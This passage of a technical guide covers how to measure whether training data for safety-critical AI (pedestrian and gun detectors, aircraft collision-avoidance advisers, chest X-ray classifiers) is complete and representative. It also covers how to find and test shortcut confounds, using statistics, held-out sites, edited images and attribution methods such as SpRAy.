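Suppose people on unlit roads in the rain make up 0.5% of the pedestrians a car will meet. A representative set of 10,000 pedestrian pictures contains 50 of them. If the detector misses 15 of the 50, its miss rate for this group is 30%, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Fifty pictures are also very few to learn from. So the team stages more until it has 1,000, which reduces the standard error to 1.4 points. These pictures now make up 9% of the data instead of 0.5%.

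Averages over the enlarged set no longer predict performance in use. If the detector misses 2% of all other pedestrians, its average miss rate is 4.6% on the enlarged set but only 2.1% on the road. The team can correct this by measuring the miss rate *e*ₖ under each condition *k* separately and weighting it by that condition's expected frequency *p*ₖ:

$$\text{miss rate in use} = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

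The correction works only if the team has tagged the conditions and estimated their frequencies. It is probably best to keep a random sample of the operating conditions separate, from the start, from a supplement of rare, dangerous cases. The supplement should include rainy, unlit roads with nobody on them, so that rain at night does not become a sign of a pedestrian.

### Measuring a mismatch in frequencies

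The usual measure of how far the data's frequencies are from the expected ones is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With *P* for the expected share of each level and *Q* for its share in the data, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

It equals zero if the two match exactly. For a detector that will work at night much more often than the team filmed at night, the calculation looks like this:

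| Light | Expected | In the data | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50% | 80% | −0.24 |
| Dusk | 20% | 15% | 0.06 |
| Night | 30% | 5% | 0.54 |
| Total | | | 0.36 |

Night contributes most to the measure because the data contain only a sixth of its expected share. The order of *P* and *Q* matters, since swapping them gives 0.24. With the expected shares first, as here, the measure is more sensitive to conditions that the data lack.

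Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose ranges for interpreting the divergence in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). They rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, below 0.30 as moderate, below 0.50 as poor and anything higher as a fail. The light example is therefore poor. But the paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, and with base 2 the same data score 0.52 and fail.

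Their second measure, Cramér's V, is

$$V = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{(Q_k - P_k)^2}{P_k}}$$

The value for the light example is 0.63, well above 0.40, where the researchers' fail range begins. They present both sets of ranges as engineering guidance rather than regulatory limits.

Data can score well on both measures even when they contain too few cases of a rare condition. Suppose a dangerous condition should make up 1% of 10,000 pictures, but the data contain one such picture instead of 100. If everything else matches, the divergence is 0.036 and V is 0.0995, which are both in the excellent range. If the condition is missing altogether, the divergence becomes infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty level a share of one in a million. With that correction, the divergence is 0.08 and V is just over 0.10, so both ratings drop only to good. For dangerous conditions, the team should set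 a minimum number of pictures instead of relying on either measure.

### Two million rows of collision-avoidance data

Stefani and colleagues wanted a method to satisfy EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, which expects developers to show that their data are both complete and representative. They arranged the two checks as a loop. The developer first compares each factor's distribution with its target and collects more data if the match is poor. Once the distributions match well enough, the developer checks whether all relevant combinations of factors occur, and returns to the start if any are missing.

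The researchers check representativeness before completeness because correcting it means adding data, which they argue would invalidate an earlier completeness check. This reasoning seems backwards. They count a combination as covered once it contains a single data point, and adding data can't undo that. Filling gaps in completeness, however, changes the frequencies on which representativeness depends. The loop repeats both checks anyway, so the order affects the amount of work more than the result.

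They tried the first check on 1.97 million rows of simulator data from earlier experiments with two systems that use neural networks to advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. They divided most factors into 100 bins and required every bin to contain at least one data point before relying on the other measures. Four of the eight factors met this condition, and all four scored excellent on both measures. The table shows one of these four and three factors that had empty bins.

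| Factor | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The altitude data filled 90% of the bins, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target was spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The choice of target may partly explain this mismatch. Stefani and colleagues recommend deriving targets from real operations or, failing that, from simulation, physical assumptions or expert judgement, in that order. For this demonstration they relied on assumptions and expert judgement, and they acknowledge that real encounters cluster near small altitude differences.

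The V of 0.17 for altitude is hard to reconcile with the formula above. By that formula, moving about 8% of the data to other bins could make it match the target, yet the data are much more concentrated than the target. The published values make more sense if the researchers also divided by the number of bins minus one before taking the root, as one passage of the paper suggests. Without that division, altitude would score about 1.7 and fail. A team that adopts the ranges should first settle on the formula and the number of bins.

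The researchers also planned to use the chi-squared test, a standard test of whether data could have come from a given distribution. They dropped it because it rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. The test statistic is *n*V², where *n* is the number of data points, so any fixed deviation becomes significant once *n* is large enough. Suppose the light data were 50.2% day, 19.9% dusk and 29.9% night, a negligible deviation. The statistic would be 0.16 with 10,000 pictures, far below the usual limit of 6.0, but 32 with 1.97 million, so the test would reject the data. The test also assumes independent observations, but successive rows of the simulator data come from the same encounter.

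For the second check, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, 2026) divided the inputs of the system that gives climb and descent advice into about 55 million combinations. They reduced these to 192,000 by leaving out the system's previous advice and the other aircraft's rate of climb, which was constant in their simulations. The 1.97 million rows of data covered 6,455 (3.4%) of the 192,000 combinations.

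The researchers then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. For example, an aircraft that climbs at most 3,200 feet per minute can't close a gap of 1,500 feet in 10 seconds. The data covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%. The script also lists every missing combination, so the team can simulate those cases.

The small final number depends on choices that a real project would have to defend. Most of the reduction came from fixing the other aircraft's rate of climb at one value and dropping the system's previous advice, but real aircraft climb and descend towards each other. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which is debatable because wrong advice from the system could make such an encounter dangerous.

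As the researchers point out, a covered combination shows only that a test included those conditions, not that the system behaved correctly. The first check also measures each factor separately, so it doesn't measure how factors occur together. The tank collection with 5% exceptions passes both checks, although the sun rule is right for 95% of its photographs. Half of the 1,000 photographs show tanks and half are sunny, so with targets of 50% the divergence is zero for both factors. All four combinations of tank and weather occur, so the data are also complete.

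### What EASA, ISO and the AI Act ask for

The most detailed official guidance is EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024). In it, EASA asks developers to define the factors of the ODD and to specify how complete and representative the data must be. To check completeness, a developer might divide the input space into boxes and count the data points in each. For representativeness, EASA suggests statistical tests, including the chi-squared test. The test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and the evaluation of the trained model should cover all pairs of factors.

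EASA does not quantify "necessary" or say how small the boxes should be. The difference can be large, as in the DLR's example, where the 192,000 combinations of three factors contain only 11,120 pairs. The concept paper says that developers must assess completeness case by case, usually with much expert judgement. It also advises them to set the requirements for a technique before selecting it, so that they don't justify a convenient result afterwards. The same advice applies to thresholds.

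The concept paper is not binding, but EASA is turning its approach into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A proposed third issue of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, according to a paper EASA (2026) presented to a conference of aviation authorities. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the comment period on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

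ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. It includes completeness and representativeness among the properties of a safe dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues consider the existing standards high-level guidance, and their framework translates such properties into measurable requirements. For example, they limit how much of a pedestrian may be hidden to 70%, a figure chosen by the developer.

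Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is law but no more precise. It requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. Another clause, quoted in EASA's slides on the aviation proposal, requires developers to look for biases that could affect people's health and safety.

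The Act does not cover exclusively military systems, and it applies to cars and aircraft mainly through their own sectors' rules. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the chapter that contains Article 10. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for many high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Some new rules under the Act apply from 2 December 2026, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026). Developers therefore need to check which date applies to their product.

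A universal threshold would make little sense, because the same gap can be harmless in one system and deadly in another. A shortage of night pictures hardly matters if the detector works as well at night as by day, but it matters a great deal if the detector misses 40% of pedestrians at night. A divergence threshold of 0.15 isn't tied to harm in this way. A developer can more easily defend a threshold by starting from an acceptable miss rate under each dangerous condition and working out how many examples are needed to demonstrate it.

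### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that a team can count only the factors it thought to list. A coverage table can be full even if the data lack a condition the table doesn't list. For example, SMIRK's data requirements covered distance, angle and movement, but its development data contained no construction worker. The concept paper likewise notes that nobody could codify every possible image background.

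One way to make the list more systematic is situation coverage, which arranges the states of the surroundings and the system in a grid and requires tests for each possible cell. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply it to faults in car cameras. They start from an existing expert list of disturbances, such as scratched lenses, vibration and low light, and sort them into five types. For each type they combine the possible states and remove contradictory combinations, which leaves grids of 12 to 108 rows. Each row becomes a condition under which the detector must still find pedestrians.

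This method probably turns up conditions that an informal discussion would miss. But the proposal includes no experiments, and experts still choose the factors. The list leaves out reflections that create ghost objects, for example, because they are not a regular form of degradation. The grids also combine factors only within a type. A scratched lens and low light belong to different types, so no row contains both, although headlights on a scratched lens at night are an obvious concern. The five grids have 252 rows in total, while combining all five would give about 80 million.

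A team can also measure coverage in a network's features, the internal numbers it computes from an input. Two pictures with the same tags can have very different features, so the team could look for regions of feature space where it has few examples. Stefani and colleagues leave this to future work and regard it as a complement to counting operating conditions. EASA suggests a simple version, in which the team projects the data onto two or three dimensions and looks for clusters and empty areas. However, an empty area may represent a combination that can't occur, and conditions that lie beyond all the existing data don't appear as a gap within them.

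The features also have to come from a suitable network. A network that learned the sun rule may represent a tank under cloud and an empty wood under cloud almost identically, so its features would not reveal the gap in the data. A network trained for a different, broader purpose is less likely to miss the same distinctions as the detector.

A method that uses features can still depend on a predefined list. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict which kinds of traffic conflict a scene contains from a self-driving system's features. People labelled some scenes, a large vision-language model learned from them and labelled many more, and the small model learned to reproduce those labels. Counting events in a large collection of recordings then takes far fewer resources. But the labels cover only 13 predefined categories, such as rear-end conflicts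 and vehicles turning across a path, so the model can't report any other kind of conflict.

To find conditions missing from its list, a team can compare its collected data directly with data from use. EASA describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that should give a high probability to data from the operating conditions and a low one to data from elsewhere. It needs no labels for what the pictures show. For example, the team can train a classifier to tell its own pictures from a random sample taken where the system will be used. If the classifier is right only half the time on new pictures, it has found no difference. If it is right 90% of the time, the team can examine what distinguishes the two sets. The difference may be harmless, such as a different image format, or it may be a condition that nobody thought of.

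Carmakers can search on a much larger scale once their vehicles are on the road. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how Waymo uses a "Critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles of autonomous travel and feeds those cases into a simulator. This method can find conditions too rare for any planned collection, but only after the system has encountered them in traffic, and it misses any mistake that the Critic doesn't detect.

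Random sampling is the simplest protection against missing a condition. If a team picks 40 sites at random from all the places where the detector will work, a condition found at 10% of sites has a 1.5% chance of being absent from all 40, even if nobody listed it. For a condition found at 1% of sites, the chance is 67%. Random sampling therefore usually covers common conditions, and the list is needed mainly for rare ones. A team that picks sites for convenience loses this protection, even if it fills every cell of its table.

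The team can estimate how much its list of conditions still lacks by having reviewers note the most unusual condition in each of several hundred random frames from different sites, then applying the Good–Turing estimate to those conditions. The estimate covers only conditions that reviewers can see, so it would not count traces of image compression or a slight difference between two cameras.

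## Finding confounds in the data and in the trained model

A coverage table shows whether each condition occurs in the data. To find a confound, a team also has to check whether the condition occurs more often with one label than with another. The easiest checks use only the records kept with the images. Others require extra training runs, edited images or a study of what the trained network responds to.

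### Tabulating the label against every recorded factor

For each factor, such as site, camera, date or type of background, the team counts how many pictures of each label have each value. Suppose it has 500 pictures with guns and 500 without, taken by two types of camera:

| | Gun | No gun |
|---|---|---|
| Camera type A | 450 | 50 |
| Camera type B | 50 | 450 |

The correlation between camera and label is

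$$\varphi = \frac{450 \times 450 - 50 \times 50}{\sqrt{500 \times 500 \times 500 \times 500}} = 0.8$$

where the denominator contains the two row totals and the two column totals. A classifier that ignored guns and recognised only the camera would be right for 90% of these pictures.

The φ coefficient can be small when one label is rare, even if the confound is strong. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show guns, and camera A took 90% of those and 10% of the rest, φ is only 0.26, although the camera separates the two classes as well as before. The team should therefore compare the shares (90% against 10%) and not rely on φ alone.

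Separate tables also miss factors that predict the label only in combination. Suppose a crew films guns at one site in the morning and at another in the afternoon, and films umbrellas at the same two sites with the times swapped. Neither site nor time correlates with the label, but the two together determine it. To find such combinations, the team can train a small model on the records alone, including file size, resolution and compression settings, which take no extra work to collect. If the model predicts the label for recordings it wasn't trained on, the records contain a confound. If it doesn't, there may still be confounds that nobody recorded.

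### Training a model on the background

The team can search for unrecorded confounds by hiding the object and training a network on the rest of the picture. If the team covers every gun with a grey box and the network still separates the two classes, the surroundings contain information about the label.

The box covering an object can itself reveal what the object is. A tall, narrow box suggests a pedestrian, and any box suggests a gun if only the pictures with guns have boxes. The team should put boxes of the same sizes, in the same places, on the pictures without the object. It should also cover a margin around each gun, because a visible arm raised to aim could also reveal the gun.

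A high score shows that a shortcut is available, but the full detector may not use it. A score near chance is reassuring only if the test is large enough. With 200 test pictures and two equal classes, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a true score of 55% could easily be mistaken for chance. The check also can't detect confounds on the object itself, such as every pistol in the collection being black and every toy brightly coloured.

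### Guessing where a picture came from

Another check is to train a classifier to identify the source of each picture. In 2011 Torralba and Efros did this with 12 popular image collections, in a test they called "Name That Dataset". A simple classifier did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that each collection had its own bias.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three much larger collections of pictures from the web. After training on a million pictures from each, a network correctly identified which collection new pictures came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on the same task. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

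As a control, they also trained a network to tell apart three random samples from a single collection. It memorised small samples perfectly but stayed at chance on new pictures. A team can run the same control by dividing one site's recordings at random into invented "sites". If a network can identify the invented site of test frames, it is probably recognising individual recordings, which means that frames from the same recording are in both the training and the test set.

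Liu and He thought their network had learned something about content, because it still scored 68% to 81% when they blurred the pictures, shrank them, added noise or changed the colours. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute most of the result to differences in original image size between the three collections. Resizing every picture to the same format leaves traces that depend on its original size. When they gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size typical of one collection, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to that collection. Networks trained only on the difference between each picture and a resized copy scored 88% to 89%, more than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

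Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the pictures by content without source labels, using features from a general-purpose network. They conclude that the collections differ little in content, because the groups matched the sources only 47% of the time. That conclusion seems too strong, because grouping finds the largest differences between pictures, which may not be the differences between collections. A simple classifier trained on the same features reached 67% accuracy. But the textures do show that a network can recognise a source without using anything in the scene.

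The distinction matters less for a gun detector than for research on bias, because a detector can use resizing traces as easily as scenery. A recognisable source gives the detector a shortcut only if the source also correlates with the label. If a network can identify the camera and the table shows φ = 0.8, the detector has such a shortcut. Recognising the camera doesn't help if every camera photographed guns and look-alikes in equal proportions. A low score from the source-naming network is good evidence against a shortcut through the source, provided that network is as capable as the detector and was trained on as much data.

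### Comparing errors by group

Once the team has a trained detector, the cheapest check is to split its test results by label and factor. Suppose the 1,000 test pictures have the same mix of cameras as above:

| Group | Pictures | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Gun, camera A | 450 | 98% |
| Gun, camera B | 50 | 60% |
| No gun, camera B | 450 | 98% |
| No gun, camera A | 50 | 60% |

Overall accuracy is 94.2%, but most errors occur on images whose camera is associated with the wrong label. The detector misses guns in camera B's images and raises false alarms on camera A's, as it would if it treated camera A as a sign of a gun. This pattern helps to rule out poor image quality from camera B as the explanation, since that should cause errors on camera B's images both with and without guns.

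With 50 pictures in a group, the standard error of the 60% is 7 points, which is precise enough here but too imprecise to detect a difference of 5 points. The check is possible only if the factor was recorded and every group contains some pictures, so it can't be done on the first thousand tank photographs.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

A more demanding check is to train on all sites but one and test on the one left out. The best-documented example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. Doctors' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

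The researchers trained networks on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, and kept those from Indiana for testing. They measured the AUC, the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | New X-rays from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
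| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

The same network that scored 0.931 on the combined test scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's. The combined test was easier because it also compared X-rays from different hospitals, so the higher score doesn't show that combining the data helped much. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one puts the pneumonia case higher in 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of pairs and lower in under 2%. The remaining pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which uses only the hospital each X-ray came from.

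A network can use the rule only if it can recognise the hospital, which turned out to be easy. A network trained to do this correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient were a strong clue but weren't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem.

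A single hospital can contain the same confound. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through the images afterwards.

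These results show that the networks could have used the hospital to predict pneumonia. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
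| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal shares, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the hospital became a better clue, the same-source score rose and the Indiana score did not. This is strong evidence, because the number of patients and the overall rate stayed the same. The decline in the Indiana scores is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and each score could be off by about 0.09 in either direction.

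The main experiment is harder to interpret than this one. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist mentioned only as a possibility, so a lower score at another hospital may partly reflect a different definition. Its patients were also sicker. A drop at a held-out site therefore shows that something changed, and the team has to find out what. The network trained on the combined data scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network, but the 0.931 score gave a false idea of how well it would do there.

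The same check works on other kinds of data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 collections of text to recognise malicious instructions to language models. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same collections and 0.912 when Fomin held out each collection in turn. Eleven collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their texts correctly by recognising the collection, which a separate classifier did with 96.6% accuracy. But a gap between the two AUCs remained for collections that contained both kinds of text, so including examples of each label from every source is not enough.

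### COVID-19 and edited images

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this practice and examined what the networks learned.

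Their Dataset I had 408 positive X-rays, mostly copied from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer comparison, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays all from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different hospitals and periods. Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new X-rays from Dataset I but lost about half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I, so collecting all the X-rays in one region had not made the networks reliable on outside data.

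DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network was not the cause. The researchers also tested whether the drop arose because the positive X-rays from scientific papers showed clearer signs of disease than those from Spain, where a laboratory test alone was enough to label an X-ray positive. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

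They then looked for the features responsible. Attribution maps, which mark the pixels that affected an answer, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. A second method used a generative network trained to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added and removed side markers and changed the borders. Such a network shows how two sources of images differ, whether or not the classifier uses those differences.

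Editing the X-rays provided more direct evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and left the rest unchanged. A marker typical of the positive source raised the network's estimate that the patient had COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered it. Any edit can disturb a network, so they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the estimate, which suggests that the networks relied on how patients were positioned.

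A team can summarise such edits in one number. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) start with pictures that lack the suspected cue and that the network does not assign to the class in question. They add the cue and measure the share of pictures that the network then assigns to that class. In their experiments, a share above 85% meant that the network relied on the cue, and a share below 10% meant that it did not.

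For the gun detector, the team might cut 200 guns out of their images and paste them onto backgrounds from other sites. If the detector then misses 24 guns that it found before, some of those misses may come from the cut edges. The team should therefore also cut out each gun and paste it back onto its own background. If that causes 4 misses, about 20 of the 24 are due to the new backgrounds. To test the effect of camera type, the team can film the same scene with both types of camera, which requires no editing. Either test applies only to the factor that changed. If the detector's results stay the same, it doesn't use that factor in those pictures, but it may still use one that nobody thought of.

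DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut can still work at a new hospital. In both datasets, their networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front or back. If more men than women had COVID-19 everywhere, a network could gain accuracy at every hospital by recognising men. Because half of the networks' performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest could have come from these shared cues, DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of disease. The part of the argument about shared cues is an inference, since they did not measure how much those cues contributed.

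Later work has looked for such cues before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detectives", each a network designed to respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts that no detective was built to detect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes tools that screen large collections for similar problems and select a subset for people to inspect.

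### Attribution maps and SpRAy

An attribution map can suggest a confound that nobody had on a list. One way to make such a map is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's score for a class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit in the network divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

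Here *R* is a unit's share of the score, and *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j* in the layer above. If a unit with a share of 0.9 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, it passes 0.6 to the first and 0.3 to the second. The pixels' shares add up to the original score.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the method to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs in 20 categories. Both recognised horses well. The maps for a neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's horse prediction but hardly affected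 the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

Nobody can study thousands of maps one at a time, and a few good ones prove little. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that individual maps cannot show that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups:

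1. Compute a map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to those most similar to it, and describe the links by a matrix.
4. Use the matrix's eigenvalues to estimate the number of groups. With *k* completely separate groups, *k* eigenvalues are zero, so a clear jump after the *k*-th smallest suggests *k* groups.
5. Have a person look at examples from each group.

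SpRAy produced four groups for the older classifier's horse pictures. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other equipment. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, it depended on the source tag.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of those that weren't square. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had already inspected maps for all 20 categories without noticing this. The researchers confirmed the finding by changing the type of padding, which strongly affected the network's answers.

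The two groups for one tag show a limitation of SpRAy, which compares maps position by position and so works best for cues that stay in one place, such as a tag or a border. A cue that moves around the picture may not form a group, and overall brightness has no location. A separate group also appears only if the classifier treats some pictures differently from others. In the reproducibility study's example, half of the handwritten zeros were red, and the maps fell into one group based on colour and one based on shape. If every zero had been red, there might have been a single group and nothing to compare it with. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to larger collections by plotting the maps as points on a plane, but a person still has to recognise which clusters are suspicious.

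### Whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut

Discoveries like the source tag and the padding don't show how often attribution maps miss a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues measured this by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, and training networks on those images. They gave one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, lists of the training images that most influenced an answer, and TCAV. TCAV measures how much a concept, such as stripes, affects the network's answer, using examples of the concept that a person supplies.

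The explanations worked reasonably well for a visible shortcut if the user already suspected it and tested pictures that contained it. On hand X-rays with the tag, the attribution maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to a map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps for normal networks, which did not use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. A map can therefore highlight a tag simply because the tag is conspicuous. The attribution maps and TCAV both had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

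Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The answers were on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the table shows the medians.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Network with shortcut, no warning | Network with shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
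| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw TCAV results rejected the faulty network, and only when they were warned. The explanations may still have had some effect, since the rating fell from 4 to 3 for two of the methods, but a neutral rating would not stop anyone from installing a detector.

Part of the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. To imitate a user who doesn't know the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from normal and faulty networks on pictures without the cue. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. But they didn't compare two normal networks, which would show how much maps differ even without a fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues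 that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation. This is compatible with the user study, because an explanation can contain information that a viewer doesn't notice.

Newer methods try to make that information easier to notice. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) find the parts of a sound clip that most affected the classifier's answer and have six audio-language models describe them. A language model then condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts for each class and keeps those on which at least three of the six models agree.

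They tested this on five pairs of sounds, such as applause with laughter and cars with male speech. For each pair, they trained a classifier on clips in which the second sound always accompanied the first, then tested it on clips with and without the second sound. Four classifiers had learned to rely on the second sound. For example, recall for the liquids classifier fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without the accompanying female speech. Recall here is the average of the share of correct answers for the target class and the share for all other classes. The method correctly identified the second sound in three of these cases. In the fourth, it described wind behind birdsong only as "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had not learned to use the clock that accompanied barking dogs, and the method correctly left the clock out.

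This result is better than the one Adebayo and colleagues obtained, because nobody had to name the shortcut in advance. But there is little evidence that the method avoids false alarms. The classifiers trained without the second sound produced no concepts for it, but their clips didn't contain it. Only the dogs and the clock tested whether the method ignores a sound that is present but that the classifier doesn't use. Some concepts were also wrong, such as "explosion" for dense applause. A language model can name laughter or a source tag but is unlikely to name a trace of image compression.

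Other researchers look for shortcuts inside the network. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scores how much each unit depends on a confound. It finds that networks only partly separate confounds from other features, and that the degree of separation varies with the network's design. Switching off a few suspicious units may therefore also affect the intended features.

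For now, a builder should use explanations to suggest confounds and a controlled comparison to test them, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the pasted tag and Bolaños and colleagues did with the two sets of clips. If the maps for the gun detector highlight a time stamp in the corner, the team can paste that stamp onto 200 pictures without guns and count the new false alarms. If the maps highlight only guns, the team still needs the group comparison and the held-out sites, because a map that marks the gun doesn't show whether the network uses the gun's shape or the camera's compression of those pixels.

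## Removing a shortcut

A team that has found a shortcut can change the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, or change the training so that the network relies on it less. Most such training methods need some pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so it makes sense to start with the data.

### Collecting the missing combinations

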